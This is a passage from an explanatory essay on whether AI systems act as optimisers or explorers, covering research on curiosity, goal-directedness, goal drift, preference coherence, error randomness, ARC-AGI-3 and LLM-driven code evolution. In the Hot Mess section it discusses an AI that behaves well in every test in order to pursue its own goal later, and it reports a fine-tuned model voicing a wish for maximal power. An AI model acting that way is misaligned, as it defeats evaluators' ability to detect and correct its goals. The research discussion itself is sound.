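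The optimiser's caution can also cost it money. If it were wrongly certain that new recipes never earn more than 0.5, it would not test one and would never discover the mistake. Aslanides and colleagues report that AIXI has this problem in general and doesn't explore enough to guarantee that it eventually does as well as it could. One proposed remedy, BayesExp, interrupts reward-seeking with a burst of exploration whenever the expected information gain passes a threshold, which falls towards zero over time. A later section discusses what can happen to agents that must explore for ever.

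### Goals that wear out

One argument that explorers differ from optimisers is that an explorer's ranking depends on what it has already seen. Under the rarity measure, an observation is worth 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, show that this causes problems in practice, because an agent that sees only its present situation earns less and less for the same action and cannot see why. When they added the record of past visits to the agents' observations, the reward became a fixed function of those observations, and the agents explored better.

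In one sense, exploring and optimising differ only in notation, because a utility function over whole histories can represent an explorer's changing ranking. The function stays the same while the history it is applied to changes. Giving the agent the same information even improves it.

The distinction still affects what we should predict. Suppose another laboratory sends detailed notes showing that a certain battery recipe lasts 3,000 charge cycles. An optimiser for charge cycles becomes more likely to make that recipe, while a knowledge-seeker becomes less likely to, because the notes already contain most of what it would learn.

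A second difference is that an explorer's targets lose their value once it reaches them. This is also easy to write as a reward function. One of the rewards that Creus Castanyer and colleagues use is 1 for a first visit and 0 for any later one. They compare it to the travelling salesman problem, a standard optimisation problem in which a salesman has to visit every city by the shortest route.

But someone who looks only at present outcomes may badly misread such an agent. The job candidate with circular preferences, discussed earlier, never stops paying the dean $20 to swap contracts. A curious candidate who wants to see what each job is like would also pay to swap A for C and then C for B. After paying $40, he has tried all three and refuses to pay for A again. Utility functions over histories can describe both men, but the functions differ, and the dean would soon be able to tell the men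 apart.

### Is there a state it wants to reach?

The third claimed difference is that an explorer has no preferred final state of the world. For information gain, the mathematics gives a surprising answer. The expected gain at each step is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty, so if the agent doesn't discount, the steps add up to

total gain = uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end

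This agent does have a preferred final state, in which its beliefs are certain. In the example with four unknown bits, it has nothing left to do after learning all four. In the version of the alarm example that Viteri and colleagues analyse, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Waiting removes all of it on average in the long run, as inspecting does. An agent that never discounts is therefore indifferent between waiting and inspecting, although it could wait a million years without being sure that the alarm won't ring.

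Rarity runs out in a similar way. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that an agent that tries to cover all reachable situations evenly ends up visiting them equally often, and learning stagnates. Compression progress need not have a limit, because the agent's history keeps growing. The agent can always take in more data that it compresses badly and then learn to compress it, which is also why Rayhawk's trick can keep working.

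Even where an explorer has a final state, that state concerns what the agent knows and leaves almost everything else open. If we know that AlphaGo tries to win, we can predict how the board will probably be scored at the end, but knowing that an agent wants to learn four bits tells us very little about what the laboratory will look like afterwards. A utility function over histories can represent the agent's goal by giving the same value to all the histories in which it learned the bits equally soon, but we still can't use that function to predict the state of the laboratory.

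Saying that some utility function over histories fits an explorer's behaviour is also uninformative on its own, because one fits Shah's twitching robot too. The claim becomes informative when the function is short and rules out some behaviour. Information gain is one such function, since an agent that maximises it will not stay in front of a television showing static when it could learn something elsewhere.

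Expected utility may also be undefined for an explorer that values each new discovery equally, for ever. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) considers utility functions over an agent's complete sequence of perceptions and shows that, under certain assumptions, every policy's expected utility is undefined if utility has no upper limit. Discounting avoids this by limiting the total, which can't exceed 100 with a discount factor of 0.99 and at most 1 point a step. But the agent then gives much more weight to what it learns soon than to what it might learn in a thousand steps.

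### Variety that no single history contains

Some kinds of exploring don't fit a utility function over one agent's history, at least not without additions. Viteri and colleagues compare ways of exploring by asking whether the evidence from one could stand in for the evidence from another. Suppose there are two unknown bits and the agent can read only one. Neither bit can stand in for the other, so neither choice counts as more exploration. This is like Thornley's preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Viteri and colleagues also construct a numerical score that always rises when exploration improves, but it needs weights for different pieces of evidence, and those weights determine which bit the agent reads.

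A search may also reward variety across many attempts. Suppose a language model answers the same question twice, and methods A and B are equally good. If we score each answer separately, using A twice is worth as much as using each method once. A search that rewards variety gives a higher score to using one of each. *Poly-EPO* (2026) trains language models to reason by scoring sets of answers for reward and diversity together. An answer that tries a new method can then become more likely even if it fails, because it improves the set. A utility function can represent this preference for variety only if it covers all the attempts together, so the training process, rather than the model giving one answer, is the natural candidate for the optimiser.

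### Which differences matter at which level?

Novelty search keeps the most novel candidates in each generation, so calling its training process an optimiser of novelty is mostly a matter of notation. As with natural selection, the label helps us predict the next few generations but little beyond them. When training rewards both a task and curiosity, our predictions should depend on whether the curiosity reward fades. If its weight, η, falls to zero, training ends by rewarding the task alone. Otherwise, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that the trained agent may settle on behaviour that is not the best for the task.

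The trained model has to be considered separately, because the formula may exist only in the training program. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats a utility function over histories as external to the agent. The function defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. A model trained with a curiosity reward may have learned only a few habits that earned the reward in training, and a model trained purely on results may have learned to investigate. To find out whether a model values information for its own sake, we could offer it information it can't use, such as a test of a new recipe on the last batch it will make. One such choice wouldn't be enough, since a model that had learned always to try new things early in a task might do the same out of habit. It would have to keep giving something up for useless information across many unfamiliar tasks, and stop when someone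 told it the answers.

In a wider system with an archive and a search loop, the loop's history matters rather than the model's. The loop has to choose where to search before it has any results. Herrmann and Schmidhuber complain that the usual measures only record progress after the agent has used the computing time, and that interestingness is "a moving target" because learning changes it. In an abstract model of compression, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. A loop that followed this rule would drop a promising battery chemistry after a long time without a breakthrough and try something unrelated. A loop built to find a longer-lasting battery would also have reason to drop that chemistry, but only for another way of making a battery.

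## Do today's models pursue goals, explore, or neither?

When the electrolyte AI tests a strange salt, it may be working on the task the company assigned, pursuing a lasting goal of its own, or exploring out of curiosity. Experiments on language models since 2025 bear on all three, though researchers have studied assigned tasks far more than what models do unprompted. Many used models that developers have since replaced, so it matters which generation of model a result comes from.

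### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Only the second kind of failure suggests that it isn't fully pursuing the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring goal-directedness, the degree to which a model uses its abilities for a given goal:

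GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than random choice.

The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, so it needs several to be sure of a height. In a separate test, the model only has to report the height of a single block, and its errors show how well it measures when that is its whole task. Everitt and colleagues use those errors to simulate the towers the model would build if it measured just as well during the tower task.

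As an invented example, suppose random pairs of blocks make towers averaging 15 centimetres, the model could reach 17 given how well it measures, and it actually reaches 16.5. It gains 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness, on some tasks, especially those that required gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but then built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement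 almost perfectly, but lost that advantage when it also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored so close to 1 that the data can't rule out full goal-directedness.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order when a tower kept falling and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Goal-directedness therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, at least when building with blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did not do as well as its abilities allowed.

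A low score has more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead of the goal in the prompt. They also left out the reasoning models of the time, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these models kept making up the environment's replies. We can therefore infer little from the results about the agents that companies were selling a year later.

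### Sticking to an assigned goal

An optimiser should also keep its goal when circumstances push against it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this with a simulated investment fund. They told a model to manage the fund for one purpose, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it owned, and then pressured the model towards another, such as profit, through news stories and emails from staff and stakeholders. These messages never directly ordered the model to change its goal.

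The drift score compares a run without pressure to a run with it. If the model puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the first run and 60% in the second, the score is 0.2. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal, models told to seek profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and models told to cut emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the models that this was their only goal and that they should ignore the other one reduced the drift in every case.

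Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. The messages worked best when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by describing how a change of course would help pension funds. Some of this drift may therefore happen because a model that has learned to be helpful gives weight to what the fund's stakeholders say they want, as many human managers would, rather than because it forgets its goal.

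In a second experiment, the models had to first pursue profit as a means of reducing emissions later, then return to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted from the goal, even after 64 simulated quarters of seeking profit, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). However, it sometimes failed to sell all its old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

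To find out why, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then kept the messages to the model but replaced its own earlier replies with random strings. The more of these replies a model saw, the more it drifted, apparently because it was continuing the pattern in front of it. This evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, a model that keeps buying oil shares because it has been buying them is better described as a device, in Orseau's sense, than as an optimiser that has switched to profit.

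Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents can also finish much longer tasks now than they could then, as a later section explains. That would be hard for agents that lost track of the task as easily as GPT-4o mini did.

### Do models have preferences of their own?

Both of those experiments gave the model its goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had assigned. They put thousands of choices between two outcomes to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, and tested whether a utility function could account for the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they allowed each outcome's utility to vary around an average:

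P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If A's average is 1 higher than B's and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick A about 84% of the time.

The fit improved steadily with the size of the model. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of preferences were circular, like those of the job candidate who kept paying the dean. If a model chose between each pair at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models form more coherent values as they become more capable, which is what we would expect from the coherence arguments.

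*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) summarises several replies. In one test, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving people from different countries, and even a model with no preference had to name a country. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. As with the training data discussed earlier, a forced choice can make incomplete preferences look complete.

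Other critics tested whether the preferences hold up elsewhere. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar took an option that a model had already chosen, added more of what made it attractive, and found that models at every level of capability often failed to choose the improved version. Trhlik and colleagues found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing. Zhou and Ackerman found that stated preferences did not predict how models behaved on real tasks. This last result matters most here because an optimiser's goal has to guide what it does, and a model could answer a questionnaire consistently without those answers guiding its behaviour.

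Graham and colleagues also ran a test of their own, in which indifference was a less likely explanation for changing answers. They wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

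effective number of positions = exp(−Σ p · ln p)

The score is 1 if all 20 answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary chat models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't show that a model is coherent, because they chose questions that developers also train models to answer in a particular way. A model can also answer every question consistently without pursuing a goal.

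The same test casts doubt on some apparent evidence for models with bad goals. Researchers often create such models deliberately by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. One well-known version of GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code and then began to express malicious aims on unrelated subjects. In the test by Graham and colleagues, it averaged about 2.4 positions per question. When they asked whether it had goals its developers hadn't intended, it answered once that it wanted as much power as possible and another time that it wanted to make the world a better place, so it is hard to say what its goal is. It also did worse than the original GPT-4.1 at school mathematics, so the fine-tuning may simply have damaged it.

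### Systematic and random mistakes

If a capable AI pursued the wrong goal, it should keep going wrong in the same direction. If it had no stable goal, its mistakes should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this contrast to ask how advanced AI is likely to fail. They put the same question to a model many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

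Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose three models each predict a battery cell's life four times, in hundreds of charge cycles. The cell will last 1,000 cycles, so the right answer is 10.

| Model | Predictions | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
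| A | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 6, 10, 6, 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Models A and B are equally inaccurate, but A always makes the same mistake, while B's mistakes cancel out on average. Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version based on log probabilities, which divides errors similarly.

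In summer 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitudes to safety. On all of them, errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions might both take longer and cause more random errors, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were more random in the long attempts, although both groups were about equally accurate.

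This suggests that failures on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model has to learn to act as an optimiser, just as it has to learn to do what people intend, and that nobody knows which behaviour will prove more robust. They also trained small models to imitate an optimising program step by step. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

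Random errors are sometimes easier to repair than systematic ones. Averaging nine independent predictions from model B would cut its variance from 9 to 1, but averaging model A's predictions would leave its error at 9. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the principle with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. However, averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as mixing the wrong chemicals.

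The paper drew strong criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence, the share of error that is random, does not measure how much error there is, so an AI that almost never failed could score near 100% and still be capable of taking over the world. A co-author replied in the comments that random failures would still be preferable, because the model's bad behaviour would be less likely to add up to a consistent plan. The co-author also apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, and the team clarified in a revision that it had measured only the make-up of errors.

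RobertM also complains that the paper assumes away a deceptive AI. The co-author answered that deception would show up as bias, because the AI would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That works if the tests catch it doing so. An AI that behaved well in every test in order to pursue its own goal later would make no errors in them, so there would be no bias to measure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly argues that as models become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals, since behaving well may also serve bad ones.

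Hägele and colleagues also reported that larger models' errors are sometimes more random than smaller models' errors, particularly on hard questions. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this result probably comes from the measure, error-incoherence, which is the share of error counted as random. In the multiple-choice version, the "average" answer is almost the same as the most common answer, so if the most common answer is right, the bias vanishes and every remaining error counts as random. A model that answers correctly 8 times out of 9 on every question therefore has an error-incoherence of 1.000, and one that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 has 0.125. As models improve, they answer more questions mostly correctly, so the measure rises even if their answers vary less.

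Simpler measures showed the opposite trend. For example, Graham and colleagues counted how often two answers to the same question disagreed. In all three families they examined (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3), the largest model's answers disagreed less often than the smallest model's, even on the hardest questions. It now seems more likely that larger models answer more consistently, at least on multiple-choice tests.

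The result about long reasoning holds up better. Models are less accurate on the questions that take them longest, so the flaw that Graham and colleagues found should have lowered the measure there, but it rose. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that it rose because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly end in more of the available answers than a short one can. In that case, the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models.

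Even if errors on long tasks are mostly random, the optimiser description could still fit the behaviour as a whole. Model B's predictions centre exactly on the right answer, much as the arrows of an archer aiming at a bullseye scatter around it. Random errors do count against the idea that a model's failures reveal a second, hidden goal. Hägele and colleagues say that a model could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers had trained into it.

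### Games without instructions

The best-known test of exploration is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win, so it has to work out both by choosing actions and seeing what changes on the screen. Later levels add new elements to the same basic rules, so the player has to remember what it has learned and revise it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and "goal acquisition" among the abilities the games require. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the aim as measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

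The score depends on the number of actions. As *VISTA* (2026) explains, a player gets full credit for a level by finishing it in as many actions as people need when they first play the game, slightly more for using fewer, and only part of the credit for using more. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation published these results for AI systems in 2026:

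| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, at release | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the program around the model that shows it the game, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% shows how much the ability to explore efficiently can depend on the wider system, since the last two results date from the same day and so don't reflect progress over time.

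The very low scores in March probably exaggerated how bad models were at exploring. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports an experiment with five games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games but use short text strings instead of pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level without instructions, although a preview version of it had scored only 0.37% in the foundation's first results. Five games are a small sample, and some of the original puzzles are spatial in a way that text can't reproduce. Still, it seems Gemini could form and test guesses about unknown rules, and that much of its trouble came from seeing and keeping track of a grid.

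By September 2026, at least one AI system could work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people do. That is a large change in six months, but it is evidence of exploring in order to complete a task. The scoring penalises extra actions, so a player that kept pressing buttons out of interest after it knew how to win would score lower. The ideal player experiments only as long as the information helps it finish, like the optimiser that tests a new battery recipe only when enough batches remain.

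The games also make it harder to distinguish an assigned goal from the model's own. Nobody tells the model what counts as winning, so it has to form the goal itself. But it does this by inferring what the designer would count as success, and succeeding in one game gives it no reason to pursue the same goal in the next.

### Do models keep giving the same answers?

An explorer should produce variety, and some researchers think language models produce too little of it. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In their main example, models are asked for a metaphor about time, and the answers supposedly fall into just two groups. They studied Qwen2.5-generation models, among others, and concluded that the remedy has to come from training.

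Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of the main results. Several kinds of analysis of what each metaphor compares time to contradicted the claim that the metaphors fall into two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe for soup. Much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same request, though some remains after a fairer comparison. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, without any new training. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

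Neither side's evidence shows much about whether a model would seek novelty. When a researcher asks for 50 metaphors in 50 separate conversations, the model can't see the other 49, so it can't avoid repeating them. A novelty search would also repeat itself if someone wiped its archive before every step. A better test would be to show the model its earlier metaphors and check whether it moves away from them without being asked.

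A related dispute concerns what reinforcement learning does to a model's range. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training that rewarded correct answers, in mathematics and programming for instance. A model's range here means the problems it can solve at least once in many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

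1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time before training and 90% of the time after, while its success rate on a harder problem falls from 2% to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But given 200 attempts at each problem, the original model is almost certain to solve the first and has a 98% chance of solving the second, which the trained model can no longer solve.

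Yue and colleagues found that the range often narrowed in this way as training went on. The trained models used lines of reasoning that the original models could already produce, and six training methods gave similar results. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning. This suggests that the training concentrated the models on reasoning that already scored well, at the expense of other approaches.

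Other researchers dispute how general this is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original range if the training problems follow a planned sequence, or curriculum. Yue and colleagues also studied models from early 2025 or before, and developers have since used far more reinforcement learning. The many mathematical results in October 2026 make it hard to believe that recent models have a narrow repertoire, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what produced those results.

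A model with a narrower range of answers could still explore during a task. It might approach every unfamiliar game the same way, by trying each button and noting the result, and still discover rules it had never seen. The range of answers matters more to someone who wants new ideas from a model, which the next section covers.

### Agents without a task

To see whether a model explores unprompted, we have to leave it without a task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an experiment that ran language models in a loop where they could think, act and comment on their own output, with a memory that lasted from one cycle to the next. The agents had no external task and could run for long periods without human intervention. Their behaviour fell into recognisable patterns that were consistent across models and runs, including what the study calls "meta-cognitive" ones, in which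 an agent thinks about its own thinking.

The consistency suggests that models have tendencies of their own even when they have no task. This could matter when an agent finishes a job early or receives an ambiguous request. But the experiment can't easily show that the agents wanted to do any of this. The loop prompts the model again at the end of every cycle, so the agent, unlike a person left alone in a room, never has the option of doing nothing. A model that has learned to produce a useful-looking reply to any prompt will produce one here too. Many texts in its training data also describe what an AI with free time might think about, and the model may be imitating them.

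If such an agent were an optimiser with a lasting goal, it should return to that goal across many runs, choose actions that advance it, and work around obstacles. If it were a curious explorer, it should drop a subject once its memory held everything it could learn about it, and turn to something it didn't yet understand. An agent that fills cycle after cycle with similar reflections on its own nature is doing neither. The experimenters could improve the test by giving the agent a small laboratory, a few questions it could answer there, and a button that ends the run.

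## What happens when language models drive an open-ended search?

Breeding programs such as those in the maze experiments make new candidates by changing old ones at random. A language model can make more sensible changes, because it can read code, guess why it performs badly and write a version that might do better. Several research groups have therefore put language models inside search loops that keep an archive. These systems have features of both an optimiser and an explorer. Engineers can remove one feature at a time to test fairly directly whether exploring adds anything to hill-climbing, the rule of always building on the best candidate so far.

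### Propose, test, archive

Suppose the battery company wants software that charges its cells quickly without wearing them out, and has a simulator that can score any charging program. The search repeats four steps:

1. The loop takes one or more programs from an archive and shows them to a language model, with their scores and a description of the task.
2. The model writes a changed version.
3. The simulator runs the new version and scores it.
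4. The loop stores the new version if it is good enough or different enough.

An engineer can make each part of the loop optimise more or explore more:

| Part of the loop | To optimise more | To explore more |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Ask for a higher score | Ask for something unlike the programs shown |
| Test | Use one fixed score | Change the tasks as the search goes on |
| Archive | Keep only the top scorers | Keep the best of each kind, or everything that runs |
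| Choice of what to build on | Take the highest scorer | Sometimes take a weak or neglected program |

FunSearch, an early system of this kind, searched for programs that solve mathematical problems. A Google DeepMind team described it in *Nature* in 2024. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) credits FunSearch and DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve with establishing the method.

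The user gives AlphaEvolve (2025) a simple program, a description of the problem and a scorer. Its language models then alter some of the better programs found so far. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the archive of programs balances score against variety in properties such as length and complexity. It can do this with several separate populations or with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid. The scorer doesn't change, so AlphaEvolve explores in order to optimise.

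*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve improved a number of known bounds, sometimes by very little. One improvement lowered the best bound for an inequality in analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote, applied the system to 67 problems.

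### Someone has to write the scorer

A problem suits AlphaEvolve if a computer can score thousands of answers without human help. One problem it has worked on is packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short program can check that no circles overlap or stick out, and then add up the radii. The battery company has no equally reliable way to score an electrolyte, because a simulated cell may behave differently from a real one.

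Writing a good scorer can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring needed to guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. A faulty scorer can misdirect the whole search. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) used a language model to look for codes that protect quantum computers from errors, and later found that the scorer had overestimated distance, the property that determines how many errors a code can withstand.

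The paper then compared methods only by the number of logical qubits their codes hold, which a computer can calculate exactly. A genetic algorithm, which breeds candidates without a language model, averaged 1,037 with 14,000 tests, while the language model averaged 704 with 213,000. The genetic algorithm had an advantage because it had to improve only that number, whereas the language-model search also had to increase distance. The result still suggests that a language model is not always the best source of variations.

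### How much does the search loop add?

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether the elaborate loops improve on simpler methods. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they compared ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, with two baselines. Independent sampling generates many separate programs with a model and keeps the best. Sampling in rounds shows the model a random selection of the previous round's programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine AlphaEvolve problems, and all three used the same model family and basic prompt.

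These are their results on five of the problems:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
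| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Of all nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sampling in rounds did so on six. AlphaEvolve's figures are only for reference, since it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve just once per problem, so small differences mean little. But both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

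This result counts against hill-climbing as much as against exploring, because neither simple method uses scores to choose what to build on. A likely explanation is that the language model now does much of what selection did in older searches. Random changes to a maze robot's network rarely help, so the search has to find the few that do and build on them. A language model has been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so its first attempt may already be good. The design of the search loop may still make some difference. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat both ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems under matched conditions.

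Reformulating the problem improved results much more than changing the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the uncertainty inequality so that programs could search a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. That improvement is about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. But people devised the new formulation, and none of the systems could have done so, because the formulation was part of the scorer.

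Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs across four systems, with 100 rounds of proposals per run. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. These lines usually returned only about five rounds after they were deleted. An archive of whole programs does not prevent this, because the model may never see the lines deleted from a program's ancestors.

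The most common edits adjusted numbers in a program, such as a step size. Changes to an algorithm's structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues tuned the numbers in 15 unfinished mathematical programs with an ordinary tuning method, using only 24 tests for each. In 13 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the entire run. Much of the late progress therefore came from tuning, which a simple optimiser could have done. The search may have contributed more at the beginning, when it found the structure worth tuning.

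### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) used a similar loop to improve programming agents. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It also keeps an archive of earlier agents, much as evolution keeps many lineages.

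Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which includes its instructions, tools and way of working. The agents can change the code but not the model. The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The search then went through 80 rounds of the following steps:

1. The loop chooses a parent from the archive.
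2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it passes this first stage.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The rule for choosing parents combines optimising and exploring in one formula. Let α be the share of tasks an agent solves and n the number of working children it already has. Its weight is

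w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible agents. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has neglected. With three invented agents, the rule gives:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
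| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the highest score, but the search will probably build on B, and it might even build on C. The only agents it never builds on are those with a perfect score, since they have nothing left to improve.

The second factor, which Zhang and colleagues call a "novelty bonus", resembles the rarity reward from the section on curiosity, since it falls each time the search produces a working agent from the same parent. It doesn't measure novelty in Lehman and Stanley's sense because the rule never compares what two agents do, so any novelty has to come from the language model's suggestions.

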